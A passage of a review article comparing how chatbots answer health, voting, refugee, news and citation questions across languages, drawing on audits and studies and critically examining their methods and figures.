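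The same three people rated both languages, so the gap can't come from Turkish answers having stricter raters. This mattered because in a trial run with 15 answers, one rater gave an average score of 3.31 and another 4.17, a difference twice as large as the gap between the languages. But all three may have expected more of the Turkish answers, which Ozcan and Allaf list as a possible cause. The raters also gave almost every answer a 4 or 5 for accuracy and hardly agreed on which answers deserved the higher score.

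Longer answers tended to score higher, and GPT-4o's answers averaged 288 words in English and 190 in Turkish. According to the paper, the score gap between the languages remains after adjusting for length.

The researchers excluded 48 of Gemini's 60 Turkish answers from the ratings because they broke off before they were finished. None of its English answers broke off. The limit of 2,000 tokens may have been the cause, but the researchers did not record why the answers stopped. A patient would have received the unfinished answers too, so the average rating for the completed ones makes Gemini look better in Turkish than it was.

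The standard for judging medical answers may also differ by language. In *Enhancing perinatal health patient information through ChatGPT* (de Vries, Baud and colleagues, 2025), eight raters scored GPT-4's advice on nutrition and warning signs in pregnancy. The median score was 5 out of 5 in English, French, German and Dutch. The team translated the Dutch and German answers into English so that everyone could rate them, but compared the answers in each language with guidelines from a different country. When asked what to do after losing amniotic fluid in the third trimester, GPT-4 recommended going to the hospital immediately. Under Dutch guidance, women with low-risk pregnancies should call their midwife, who visits them at home. Naming the country in the question did not change GPT-4's answer.

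The answers also differed in detail between languages, despite their high medians. GPT-4 suggested consulting a health professional on nine of the ten nutrition topics in English and French, six in Dutch and none in German.

### References in answers about autism

Few of these studies count the sources in each answer. *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use* (Rakap, Gulboy and colleagues, 2025) counts them in answers to 44 questions that parents might ask about autism. In May 2025, the researchers put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in English from the United States, England and Türkiye, and in Turkish from Türkiye only. ChatGPT gave no references in any setting. The table shows the average number of references per answer for Gemini and Copilot, and the share of links to .org, .gov or .edu addresses, which the researchers call scholarly.

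| Location and language | Gemini, references per answer | Gemini, "scholarly" | Copilot, references per answer | Copilot, "scholarly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 7.36 | 74% | 0.75 | 42% |
| England, English | 5.82 | 66% | 2.30 | 42% |
| Türkiye, English | 2.57 | 62% | 1.45 | 36% |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 1.32 | 31% | 0.93 | 27% |

Gemini gave more than five times as many references when asked in English from the United States as when asked in Turkish from Türkiye, but most of this gap came with the change of location. When the researchers asked in English from Türkiye instead of the United States, Gemini's average fell by 4.79 references. Switching from English to Turkish within Türkiye lowered it by only another 1.25, which could be due to chance because the number of references in the English answers from Türkiye varied so much between questions. However, different researchers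 collected the answers in different countries, and each question was asked only once in each setting.

The source types are less certain because the paper's text and its table of web addresses label the scholarly and commercial links in opposite ways. The percentages above follow the text. If the table is right, they are the shares of .com and .net addresses instead. The categories are also crude, since anyone can register a .org address, and the website of Britain's National Health Service ends in .uk, which counts as "other".

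The comparison within Türkiye is better evidence about accuracy. Copilot's average score was 3.68 out of 4 in English and 3.30 in Turkish, while ChatGPT's was about 3.91 in English and 3.77 in Turkish. Each score averages ratings for correctness, clarity and conciseness, so answers can lose marks for wordiness as well as for errors. ChatGPT had the highest scores in both languages despite naming no sources, so the number of references is a poor guide to accuracy. The number of references also doesn't show whether the sources support the answers, which researchers have checked for citations on mental health.

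## Audits of public chatbots' answers

An audit tests a chatbot as released, with the search engine and hidden instructions its developer chose. The answers are therefore closer to what users get than answers from experiments in which researchers supply the documents. Many audits cover elections and news because the facts change so often that a chatbot has to look them up.

### Voting questions in English and Spanish

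*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit research group, tested how well six models answer questions about voting in the United States. The researchers wrote 20 questions for each of ten states. Fifteen were ordinary, such as whether someone else may return a voter's ballot, and five contained a false or disputed claim. In June 2026, they asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Web search was on, and requests in both languages appeared to come from the state in question. Location therefore can't explain a difference between the languages, though it could in the study of autism answers.

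Before grading answers to the ordinary questions, the researchers used official sources to list what a complete answer to each question needs, including deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes to the law. An LLM compared each answer with the list and pointed out possible problems. Seven analysts then assigned the grades.

| Grade | What it means | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Current, and covers what the question asks | 71% | 55% |
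| Incomplete or unclear | The core is right, but a voter who relied on it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected | 16% | about 26% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | Presents old rules as current, or contradicts the official ones | 12% | 18% |

The share of accurate and complete answers was 16 percentage points lower in Spanish. (One passage gives the gap as 14 points, but the percentages don't support that.) Incomplete answers account for about 64% of the gap, or ten points, and outdated or inaccurate answers account for the other six.

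With 900 answers per language, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 12 to 20 points. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this, because the answers come from only 150 questions. The researchers asked each question once per language, so they could not measure how much answers vary when a question is repeated in the same language. But all six models did worse in Spanish, whereas random variation would have raised some models' Spanish scores and lowered others'. The table shows the percentage of accurate and complete answers for each model.

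| Model | English | Spanish | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | 60 to 64 | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 | 23 |

A high score in English did not guarantee a similar score in Spanish. Gemini did almost as well as GPT-5.5 in English but lost about three times as many points in Spanish. GPT-5.5 gave 134 good answers out of 150 in English and 123 in Spanish, a difference that could be due to chance.

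The analysts knew which language they were grading. To check for bias, they reread side by side the 300 answers whose English and Spanish grades differed most, but they don't report how many grades this changed. They chose states with lawsuits, past controversies or recent changes to election law, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide.

Only Muse Spark's answers came from the chatbot that the public uses, where analysts typed the questions in by hand. The other five models' answers came through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards of the companies' apps. So a voter using ChatGPT or Claude might have received a different answer.

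An earlier test by two nonprofit newsrooms, Proof News and Factchequeado, also found more errors in Spanish. They rated models' answers about the 2024 presidential election before it took place, as Salomon and Burke (2024) describe in *Latino voters say they're being targeted by AI-generated ads in Spanish*. More than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. Meta's Llama 3 was wrong in nearly two-thirds of its Spanish answers and about half of its English ones.

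One question in that test was what it means to be a "federal only" voter. In Arizona, this is someone who has not given the state proof of citizenship and can vote only in presidential and congressional elections. Llama 3 answered that it meant residents of territories such as Puerto Rico, who can't vote for president. Claude told the user to contact the election authorities in their country, such as Mexico or Venezuela, apparently because the question was in Spanish. The ISD researchers largely avoided this ambiguity about the user's location by naming the state in almost every question. Their questions and grades differ from those of 2024, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much chatbots improved in between.

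### What the Spanish answers left out

The incomplete answers typically lacked something a voter would need to act on them. Some left out a deadline or part of the list of accepted identity documents. Others didn't mention that a voter without the required ID can cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, or longer, so comparing word counts would have missed the problem. Some Spanish answers also translated election terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

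The models did especially badly in Spanish when asked whether people can vote by mail in a given state. Only 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer for just one of the ten states, and DeepSeek for two.

Part of this gap may come from differences in the questions. For Michigan and Pennsylvania, only the English version asks whether voters have to request a mail ballot each time or each year. If the analysts expected the Spanish answers to cover this too, they marked them down for omitting something the question hadn't asked for. But these two states, out of ten, could account for at most 20 of the 35 points.

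At least nine of the 150 ordinary questions have such a mismatch. Most of the nine Spanish versions leave out a follow-up question, and two, for Ohio and Utah, leave out the name of the state. Together, the nine can explain at most six points of the overall 16-point gap, and probably far fewer.

De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to models omitting facts rather than not knowing them. Answers about Utah show that models can leave out a fact they are able to find. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. When asked three broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the number in only 9 of 36 answers, and explained the signature check in four of those. Models in the supplied-document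 experiments also used a fact better when the question asked for it directly. But the ISD researchers did not ask follow-up questions in Spanish to see whether the missing details would appear, so their explanation remains an inference.

Some errors were common in both languages. Arizona voters have five calendar days after Election Day to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. No model answered more than 70% of the Arizona questions accurately and completely, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. The researchers suspect that up-to-date information was hard for all the models to find. Scores in Ohio ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that good sources were available and some models used them better than others.

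Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) collects answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small to 120 expert-written prompts. The prompts are questions that refugees and asylum seekers might ask, in English, Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. Eight linguists made 655 evaluations of the answers. Respond Crisis Translation, the translators' group that supplied the linguists, reports in its summary, *Lost in AI mistranslation*, that every model's non-English answers were less accurate and less specific than its English ones. The gaps were largest in Kurdish and Pashto.

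In one scenario, someone with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss says they can't see a doctor because they are undocumented, and asks for herbal remedies. Every non-English answer listed herbal remedies. Gemini sometimes refused in English, explaining that the symptoms could be serious and recommending medical care, but it never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish. Testing only one English answer could therefore have missed this difference.

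Other bad advice came from misjudging the person's situation, as when one Farsi answer told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. The summary doesn't give error rates by language, and newer models have replaced the three in the test, so it is better evidence of the kinds of failure that occur than of how common they are now.

The project also compared the linguists with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The linguists found differences in tone and empathy between languages in 241 cases, and the judge in 159. The linguists often chose "unsure" when rating fairness, but the judge never did. In several cases, the judge also recorded a safety warning that the answer didn't contain. Relying on this judge alone would have made the non-English answers look better than they were.

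### False claims in the question

Each of the five remaining ISD questions per state contained a false or misleading claim. One, for example, asked why Colorado is against cleaning its voter rolls. An LLM classified each of the chatbots' answers as rejecting the claim, affirming it, taking no clear position or declining to respond. It then checked for other features, such as a link to an official source.

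The language gap almost disappeared here. The models rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in four of 300 English answers and seven of 300 Spanish ones. A manual check of 5% of the answers found that the grader was right 92% to 100% of the time, so its errors may have created or hidden a two-point difference. Muse Spark rejected more false claims in Spanish (82%) than in English (76%), a difference of only three answers out of 50.

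One question asked how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. GPT-5.5 estimated "roughly 0–20" in a typical major election, cited a real audit and added that the number was not in the hundreds or thousands. Under the strict grading rules, this counted as affirming the claim, because nobody can count undetected votes and the estimate had no basis. Many readers would probably have taken the answer as a denial of widespread fraud.

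The contrast with the ordinary questions may arise partly because one sentence can be enough to reject a false claim, while a complete answer about voter registration needs every relevant deadline and exception. Journalists have also covered many of the false claims extensively, which makes them easier to refute. Only Grok rejected the claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

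NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and sells data to AI developers, has found larger differences between languages. *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025) describes its audit of ten chatbots in seven languages, using false claims from the news. The failure rate was 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in both German and English, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. NewsGuard announced that chatbots spread misinformation more readily in languages other than English, but the failure rates were lower in French and Italian than in English. *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) defines a failure as either a false claim or a non-response, so the failure rate would not distinguish chatbots that repeated false claims from those that declined to answer.

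A newer NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), counts false answers separately. It tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favor the Chinese government. Each chatbot was asked about each claim in English and Mandarin, with a neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true. The chatbots gave false information in 33% of the Mandarin answers and 24% of the English ones. Eight did worse in Mandarin, while the other three, ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi, did worse in English.

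In one example, Mistral's chatbot was asked whether millions of Taiwanese people had signed an online petition to impeach their president. It answered in English that there was no credible evidence of this, but in Mandarin it confirmed the claim and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Answers in Mandarin also cited Chinese-language sites of the Russian state outlet Sputnik nine times, while the English answers never cited Sputnik.

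Lin and Blachez conclude that the sources explain the gap. This is plausible, since a chatbot that finds mostly state media in Mandarin may repeat what they report. But they didn't give the same chatbot English sources for a Mandarin question, so the audit can't separate the effect of the sources from that of the language. The evidence is also weaker than 220 answers per language would suggest, because the answers cover only ten claims. The figures by topic don't fully match the overall ones either. The Mandarin rate was 38% for the five claims about Taiwan and 25% for the five about the West, which averages to about 32%.

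### Answers without a linked source

The ISD models linked to sources less often in Spanish than in English, although they rejected false claims about equally often in both languages. About 3% of the English answers to these questions (roughly nine) had no linked source, compared with about 17% of the Spanish ones (roughly 50). This difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it appeared in every model except Muse Spark. The models directed readers to an official source in 81% of English answers and 69% of Spanish ones.

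For ordinary voter questions, the mix of sources was similar in English and Spanish. Government sites received 60% of the 9,757 citations overall, and civic nonprofits another 25%. The sources could still differ in quality between the languages, because a detailed English page and a brief Spanish one from the same state both count as government sites.

The number and type of citations were poor guides to a model's accuracy. The two best models were GPT-5.5, which gave the fewest citations (867, 95% of them to government sites), and Gemini, which gave 2,648, 38% of them to government sites. However, answers with no citations tended to be worse. Only a third of them were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues say this is probably because the model hadn't searched the web. They classified the cited sites but did not report checking whether the pages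 supported the answers.

A comparison of English and Persian answers shows what users could see when a chatbot does not run a search. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. It asked each chatbot every question ten times in each language. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports 800 responses to eight prompts, but eight prompts would produce only 640. The number of prompts is probably the mistake, since ten would produce 800 and a table of sample answers includes a "Prompt 10".

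ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian answers. Persian answers from several models also seemed not to take the war with Iran into account. Claude's English answers to a question about whether Americans were dying for Israel in that war gave the war's start date and the number of US soldiers killed. One Persian answer stated that there was officially no direct war between the two countries, and others described what the United States would probably do if one broke out.

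The chatbots may have searched the web for English questions but often answered Persian ones from memory, which would explain the missing links and outdated information. However, the researchers did not record whether the chatbots searched, and they write that the cause is unclear. They also could not compare Claude's citations, because copying its answers removed them.

The researchers repeated each question ten times, so they could have measured how much answers varied within each language, but they report mostly themes and examples. They used Gemini to translate the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20. They wrote the questions from the viewpoint of someone who may have encountered conspiracy theories, and some questions contained slurs, so their finding that Persian answers were less likely to reject antisemitic ideas may not apply to ordinary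 questions. ChatGPT's complete lack of Persian links is harder to attribute to translation or to the analysts' judgment.

### News questions in six languages

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well chatbots find facts in the day's news. Every day from February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. For each language, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions a day about details such as a number, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots with web search then answered all 2,100 questions. The table shows the percentage they got right.

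| Model | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
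| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where their average score was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They did not generally do worse outside English, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok did slightly better in Arabic and Russian than in English.

However, the Hindi questions were about different events from the English ones, because journalists at each BBC service choose and write their own stories. BBC Hindi had more articles on local news, transport and education, which the chatbots did worse on in every language. When the researchers compared only questions about education, Hindi still came last, but by a smaller margin. They conclude that language and search coverage matter more than topic. They may be right, but even within education, a Hindi story can be more local than a French one. Asking the Hindi questions in English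 as well would have been a better test.

The multiple-choice format produces higher scores than ordinary use would. On one day in April, the researchers repeated the test without answer options, and average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. The drop varied by language. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 32 points in Arabic, although that result comes from 25 questions. The similar scores in five of the languages might therefore not hold when people type their own questions.

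### Whether search explains the gap in Hindi

Suzgun and colleagues argue that the chatbots understood Hindi but failed to find the right pages. Three LLMs sorted the 1,497 wrong answers from all six languages by cause. They attributed 39% to finding nothing useful, 33% to finding a page on the right topic with different details, and only 3% to misreading a correct source. The sorting is approximate because all three LLMs agreed on just over half of the errors, and because it is hard to tell from an answer what the search returned.

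With web search off, GPT-5 got about 58% of the English questions right and about 60% of the Hindi ones. With search on, its score rose by 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi, so the gap appeared only when the model could search. This suggests that poor Hindi wasn't the main problem, since it should have lowered the Hindi score without search too. However, the Hindi questions may have been easier to guess, which would have raised that score.

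Grok's citations fit the same explanation. It cited BBC News about eight or nine times a day for each of the other languages but only about twice a day for Hindi. It apparently found the original stories much less often in Hindi, the language in which it made the most mistakes. The other chatbots rarely cited the BBC in any language, possibly because the BBC restricts automated access to its site, so this comparison is possible only for Grok.

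The researchers also suspect that Hindi questions led the chatbots to English pages with different facts. In their example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping sources give 10% to 12%. Asked in Hindi, GPT-5 answered 10%. The answer counted as wrong because it didn't match the article, but the researchers didn't establish which figure is more accurate. The figures may differ because they cover different years or define merchant sailors differently.

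English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of any Hindi news outlet. But it received only 3.1% of the citations, so its rank doesn't show that the chatbots relied mainly on English sources. It was also among the three most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, on which the chatbots did about ten points better than on Hindi ones. Citing English pages therefore can't explain the gap by itself. The number of suitable Hindi pages that the search engines had indexed may matter more. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have produced more English results than someone in India would get.

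Public broadcasters have tested news answers in more languages, but their published figures give little information about differences between those languages. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 members of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 18 countries and 14 languages. The EBU and the BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. On the BBC's own questions, the share fell from 51% in a test earlier that year to 37%. According to beSpacific's copy of the broadcasters' announcement, *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems.

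In its press release, EBU (2025) concluded that the problem "is not tied to language, market or AI assistant". Errors did occur in all the languages tested, but their rates could still differ between languages. The rates differed between assistants, as 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant problem, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. Journalists from the participating broadcasters graded the answers, so a comparison of languages would also need evidence that their grading was equally strict.

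## Audits of the sources that chatbots cite

Chatbots with web search show which pages they cite, so researchers can compare sources across languages without grading the answers. Counting links takes much less work than checking facts, and a small team can cover thousands of links. However, counting them doesn't establish whether the cited pages support the answers.

### Mental health questions in seven languages

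Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, recorded every source that three free products cited in answers about mental health. The products were ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above Google's search results. The team asked 20 questions in English and three of them in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. The three questions were how depression is diagnosed, what crisis resources exist for suicidal thoughts, and which sources of mental health information are most trustworthy. In June and July 2026, seven annotators asked each product each question ten times per language, adding "List your Sources" half the time.

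Answers to the three questions cited an average of 12.3 sources in English and 9.2 in the other languages. Among the other languages, the average ranged from 11.2 in Spanish to 7.1 in Twi. Languages with more text online didn't always average more sources. Answers in Japanese, a high-resource language, averaged 7.6, while those in Nepali averaged 9.9.

Much of the gap comes from ChatGPT, which averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 in all seven languages, probably because it displays a nearly fixed number of sources. Without ChatGPT, the English average would be about 9.7. A few answers with very long lists also raise ChatGPT's averages. Across all 20 English questions, its mean was 32 sources, but the median for each of the three products was between 10 and 12. The overall gap of three sources has a rough 95% interval of about 0.5 to 5.5,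 which is too narrow because the answers come from only three questions.

Answers with no sources matter more to a reader than the difference between nine links and twelve. ChatGPT cited nothing in 33% of its Twi answers (10 of 30) and 23% of its Japanese ones (7 of 30), compared with 12% in the other five languages together, including English. The higher rate in Twi probably isn't due to chance, though the one in Japanese could be. Google's AI Overview cited nothing in 30% of its Hindi answers, compared with 5% in the other languages.

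Someone who asks a question only once may get an answer without sources more often than these percentages suggest. The team told annotators to repeat a question up to five times if the answer had no sources, and the data may include the later answers.

The wording of the questions also varied. Native speakers translated them, but the Spanish question about crisis resources lacks a verb and contains *ideales* ("ideals") where it needs *ideas*. The Japanese version is a broader question about what support exists to prevent suicide. The Spanish errors don't seem to have reduced the number of sources much, since only English had more.

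### Whether the chatbot searches at all

Nguyen and colleagues also sent the same questions to models through the companies' developer interfaces, which record whether a model searched the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini searched when answering 19% of the English questions that didn't ask for sources and 99% of those that did. The published totals imply that in the other six languages it searched when answering 4 of 90 questions that didn't ask for sources and 69 of 90 that did. Whenever it didn't search, it cited nothing, but its answers still averaged more than 1,300 characters.

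The English figures cover all 20 questions and those for the other languages cover only three, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of language. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model runs the free version of ChatGPT. But a model that is less likely to search in some languages would produce the pattern in the main audit, and could also explain why Spanish election answers more often lacked a linked source. If so, a user could sometimes get sources by asking for them.

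### Pages in the reader's language

Nguyen and colleagues used two measures of whether sources suited the language of the question. The narrower one counts sites whose address ends in the code of a country where people speak the language, such as .jp for Japan or .mx for Mexico. The broader one also counts other pages whose address indicates the language, for example through a language code or words in the language's script. The table shows the results for the three products combined.

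| Language | Sources per answer | On a national domain | On a national domain or marked as in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 7.6 | 77% | 78% |
| Spanish | 11.2 | 11% | 46% |
| Ukrainian | 9.0 | 31% | 43% |
| Twi | 7.1 | 3% | 38% |
| Hindi | 10.4 | 12% | 36% |
| Nepali | 9.9 | 4% | 25% |

Counting only national domains misses suitable pages because many organizations publish in several languages on one site. Spanish answers often cited the Spanish section of MedlinePlus, a US government health site whose address ends in .gov. Ukrainian answers cited pages that foreign governments had written for refugees. The broader measure includes such pages, which raises the Spanish figure from 11% to 46%.

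Nguyen and colleagues cite the 11% as evidence that the products consistently prioritize English-language sources. Their broader measure contradicts this use of the figure, since many of the other Spanish citations led to pages in Spanish. They also suggest a better explanation, that the products cite whatever established pages exist in a language. Japan has many health sites of its own, while much of the Spanish material comes from the United States. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the team didn't measure how much suitable material each language has.

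The broader measure also misclassifies some pages. It counts an English page on an Indian .in site as suitable for a Hindi question, but excludes a Hindi page on a .com site if nothing in the address reveals the language. The code "tw" stands for Twi in the standard list of language codes and for Taiwan in the list of country codes, so software could mistake a Taiwanese page for a Twi one. The 38% for Twi is surprisingly high for a language with so little text online, and someone should check it by opening the pages.

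A page can be in the reader's language but contain information that doesn't apply in their country. MedlinePlus can explain the symptoms of depression to someone in Lima, but a US crisis line is of little use there. All the annotators were in the United States, so the products may have cited more American pages than they would for a user in Peru or Ghana.

### Changing the language but not the country

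In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) separated the effects of language and location. They used software to send Google 120 popular health searches, on subjects such as diabetes, HIV and acupuncture, as if from different countries. For four countries, they sent the searches both in English and in another language. The table shows the share of sources in Google's AI Overviews that were on the country's own domain.

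| Simulated location | In English | In the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

The share of local sources was 3.5 times as high in the other language for Japan and Singapore and 13.5 times as high for South Korea. These ratios exaggerate the differences between countries because South Korea's initial share was close to zero. The increases were more similar in percentage points, ranging from 29 to 41. Zha and Chang repeated searches during May 2026 and found only minor changes in the responses, so chance is unlikely to explain the increases.

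The study describes the other language as each country's official or main one, but its searches were translated only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The searches for Malaysia and Singapore must therefore have been in Chinese. Malaysia's official language is Malay, and English is one of Singapore's four official languages. The study shows a large effect of language in all four places, but it doesn't show what someone searching in Malay would see.

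For searches in English, the share of local sources also varied with location, from 48% in Australia and 41% in the United Kingdom to 2% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. Rakap and colleagues' study on autism found that the number of references in English answers varied with location too. Auditors who send every question from one country will therefore miss part of what users elsewhere see, and those who change country and language together can't tell which caused a difference.

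Zha and Chang's measure has the same weakness as the mental health audit's use of national domains. It counts a Korean hospital's .com site as foreign and an English page on a .kr site as local. The switch to Korean may therefore have increased the number of Korean-language pages by more or less than these percentages suggest.

### How much the sources overlap

For *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues measured the Jaccard overlap between the sites cited in English and those cited in each of five other languages. They wrote 100 questions in English asking for rankings of products such as laptops and electric cars, and used GPT-4o to translate them into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish. They then put the questions in all six languages to Google's ordinary search and to versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity with web search.

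GPT cited almost entirely different sites when the language changed, with an overlap close to zero for all five languages and all ten types of product. Google's overlap was mostly between 0 and 0.1. Perplexity's was mostly similar, though it was 0.22 for laptops in English and German. Gemini's was somewhat higher, with a maximum of about 0.32, and Claude's was the highest.

As a same-language baseline, the team also tried seven rewordings of each English question, such as asking for a reason for each choice or reducing the question to keywords. For GPT, Gemini and Perplexity, the overlap between the original and a reworded question was often 0.3 to 0.7, well above the typical overlap between languages, so language had an effect beyond wording. Some rewordings also changed the task, for example by requiring quotations, which would tend to lower the baseline.

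The evidence is less clear for Google's ordinary search. Many English rewordings produced an overlap of only about 0.1, hardly more than a translation did, although reducing the question to keywords often left more than half of the sites unchanged. The team did not run the rewording test on Claude.

Claude's sources changed less between languages because it still cited mainly English sites when the question was in another language, while GPT and Perplexity cited more sites in the language of the question. High overlap is therefore not necessarily good for the reader.

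The team compared the main part of each web address, so the English and German editions of Wikipedia would count as one site, but amazon.com and amazon.de as two. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so its ranking of the chatbots is probably out of date.

### A working link can still be useless

None of these audits tested whether the cited pages support the answers. Nguyen and colleagues checked that each web address was in a valid format, but not that it opened or led to a relevant page. If a chatbot gives 12 links in English and nine in Hindi, the Hindi answer might still have more links that support it.

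The annotators noticed some links that were clearly irrelevant. One answer to a Hindi question about diagnosing depression included a page selling Broadway tickets for *Hamilton*, next to results about the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. An answer to an English question about anxiety medication included a link to Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise among a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. Readers would spot these errors at once, but they would not immediately notice that a respectable page about depression lacks the figure or warning the answer attributes to it.

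The site a source comes from is a similarly weak guide to its quality. In Zha and Chang's study, YouTube was the site Google's AI Overviews cited most often in the United States. Across countries, the YouTube channels cited in English ranged from hospital groups such as Mass General Brigham to The Infographics Show, which has no medical credentials. Counting citations by site puts all these channels in one category. For the same reason, the prominence of English Wikipedia in answers to Hindi news questions doesn't show whether its articles contained the facts.

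Experiments that supply the documents, such as the one by Ki and colleagues, can test more directly whether a cited source supports a statement, but public chatbots also have to find the pages and write the sentences themselves.

### References to works that don't exist

When a chatbot answers without web search, the works it cites may not exist. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked 636 references in short papers that ChatGPT had written. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Most of the fabricated articles were attributed to real journals, so recognizing the journal did not help identify them. Both models fabricated 70% of the book chapters they cited.

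Naser's newer audit found that the problem persists, but that the measured rate depends heavily on the definition. The audit collected 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized models in four academic fields. Under the strict standard, which requires a close match with a database entry, 11.4% to 56.8% of references failed, depending on the model. But 58% of the failures narrowly missed the threshold, and when another model searched the web for 75 references with such scores, it classified 71 as genuine. Only 6% of the failures bore no resemblance to any work in the databases. Most failures were therefore probably real works with wrong or incomplete details.

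A looser standard that accepts these near matches gives a better idea of how many cited works don't exist. The table compares the two standards for some of the models. It also includes results from *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and counted a reference as invalid if its title didn't closely match a real one.

| Model | Naser, strict standard | Naser, looser standard | Xu and colleagues |
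|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% | not tested |

The studies disagree even about the same model. Llama 4 Maverick looks slightly better than DeepSeek by Naser's looser standard, but three times as bad in the study by Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues asked models for 10, 20 or 30 references at once, which may have led them to invent some. Across all their models, the rates of invented references ranged from 14% to 95%.

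Naser's failure rates also depend on the request. They were 74% for prompts asking for recent papers and 55% for prompts asking for classic ones. The overall rates in the table are lower, probably because they include prompts that gave the model a list of real papers to choose from. Failure rates also varied by academic field, with 27% for language technology and AI and 50% for structural engineering.

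None of these three studies varied the prompt language. Readers also cannot compare an English rate from one study with an Arabic or Spanish rate from another, because differences in the request, field and matching rules can easily outweigh any effect of language. Naser calls for tests with multilingual data to see whether the audit's results hold for other kinds of scholarship.

### The same legal questions in Arabic and English

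Very few studies change only the language of the prompt and then check the citations. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) does this for articles of two data protection laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The test has 60 questions about each law, each in both Arabic and English. Some ask which article covers a subject, such as sending personal data abroad. Others suggest an article and ask whether it is the right one. The rest are traps with no correct article to cite, such as a question about which article of the Saudi law sets a 72-hour deadline that appears only in separate regulations.

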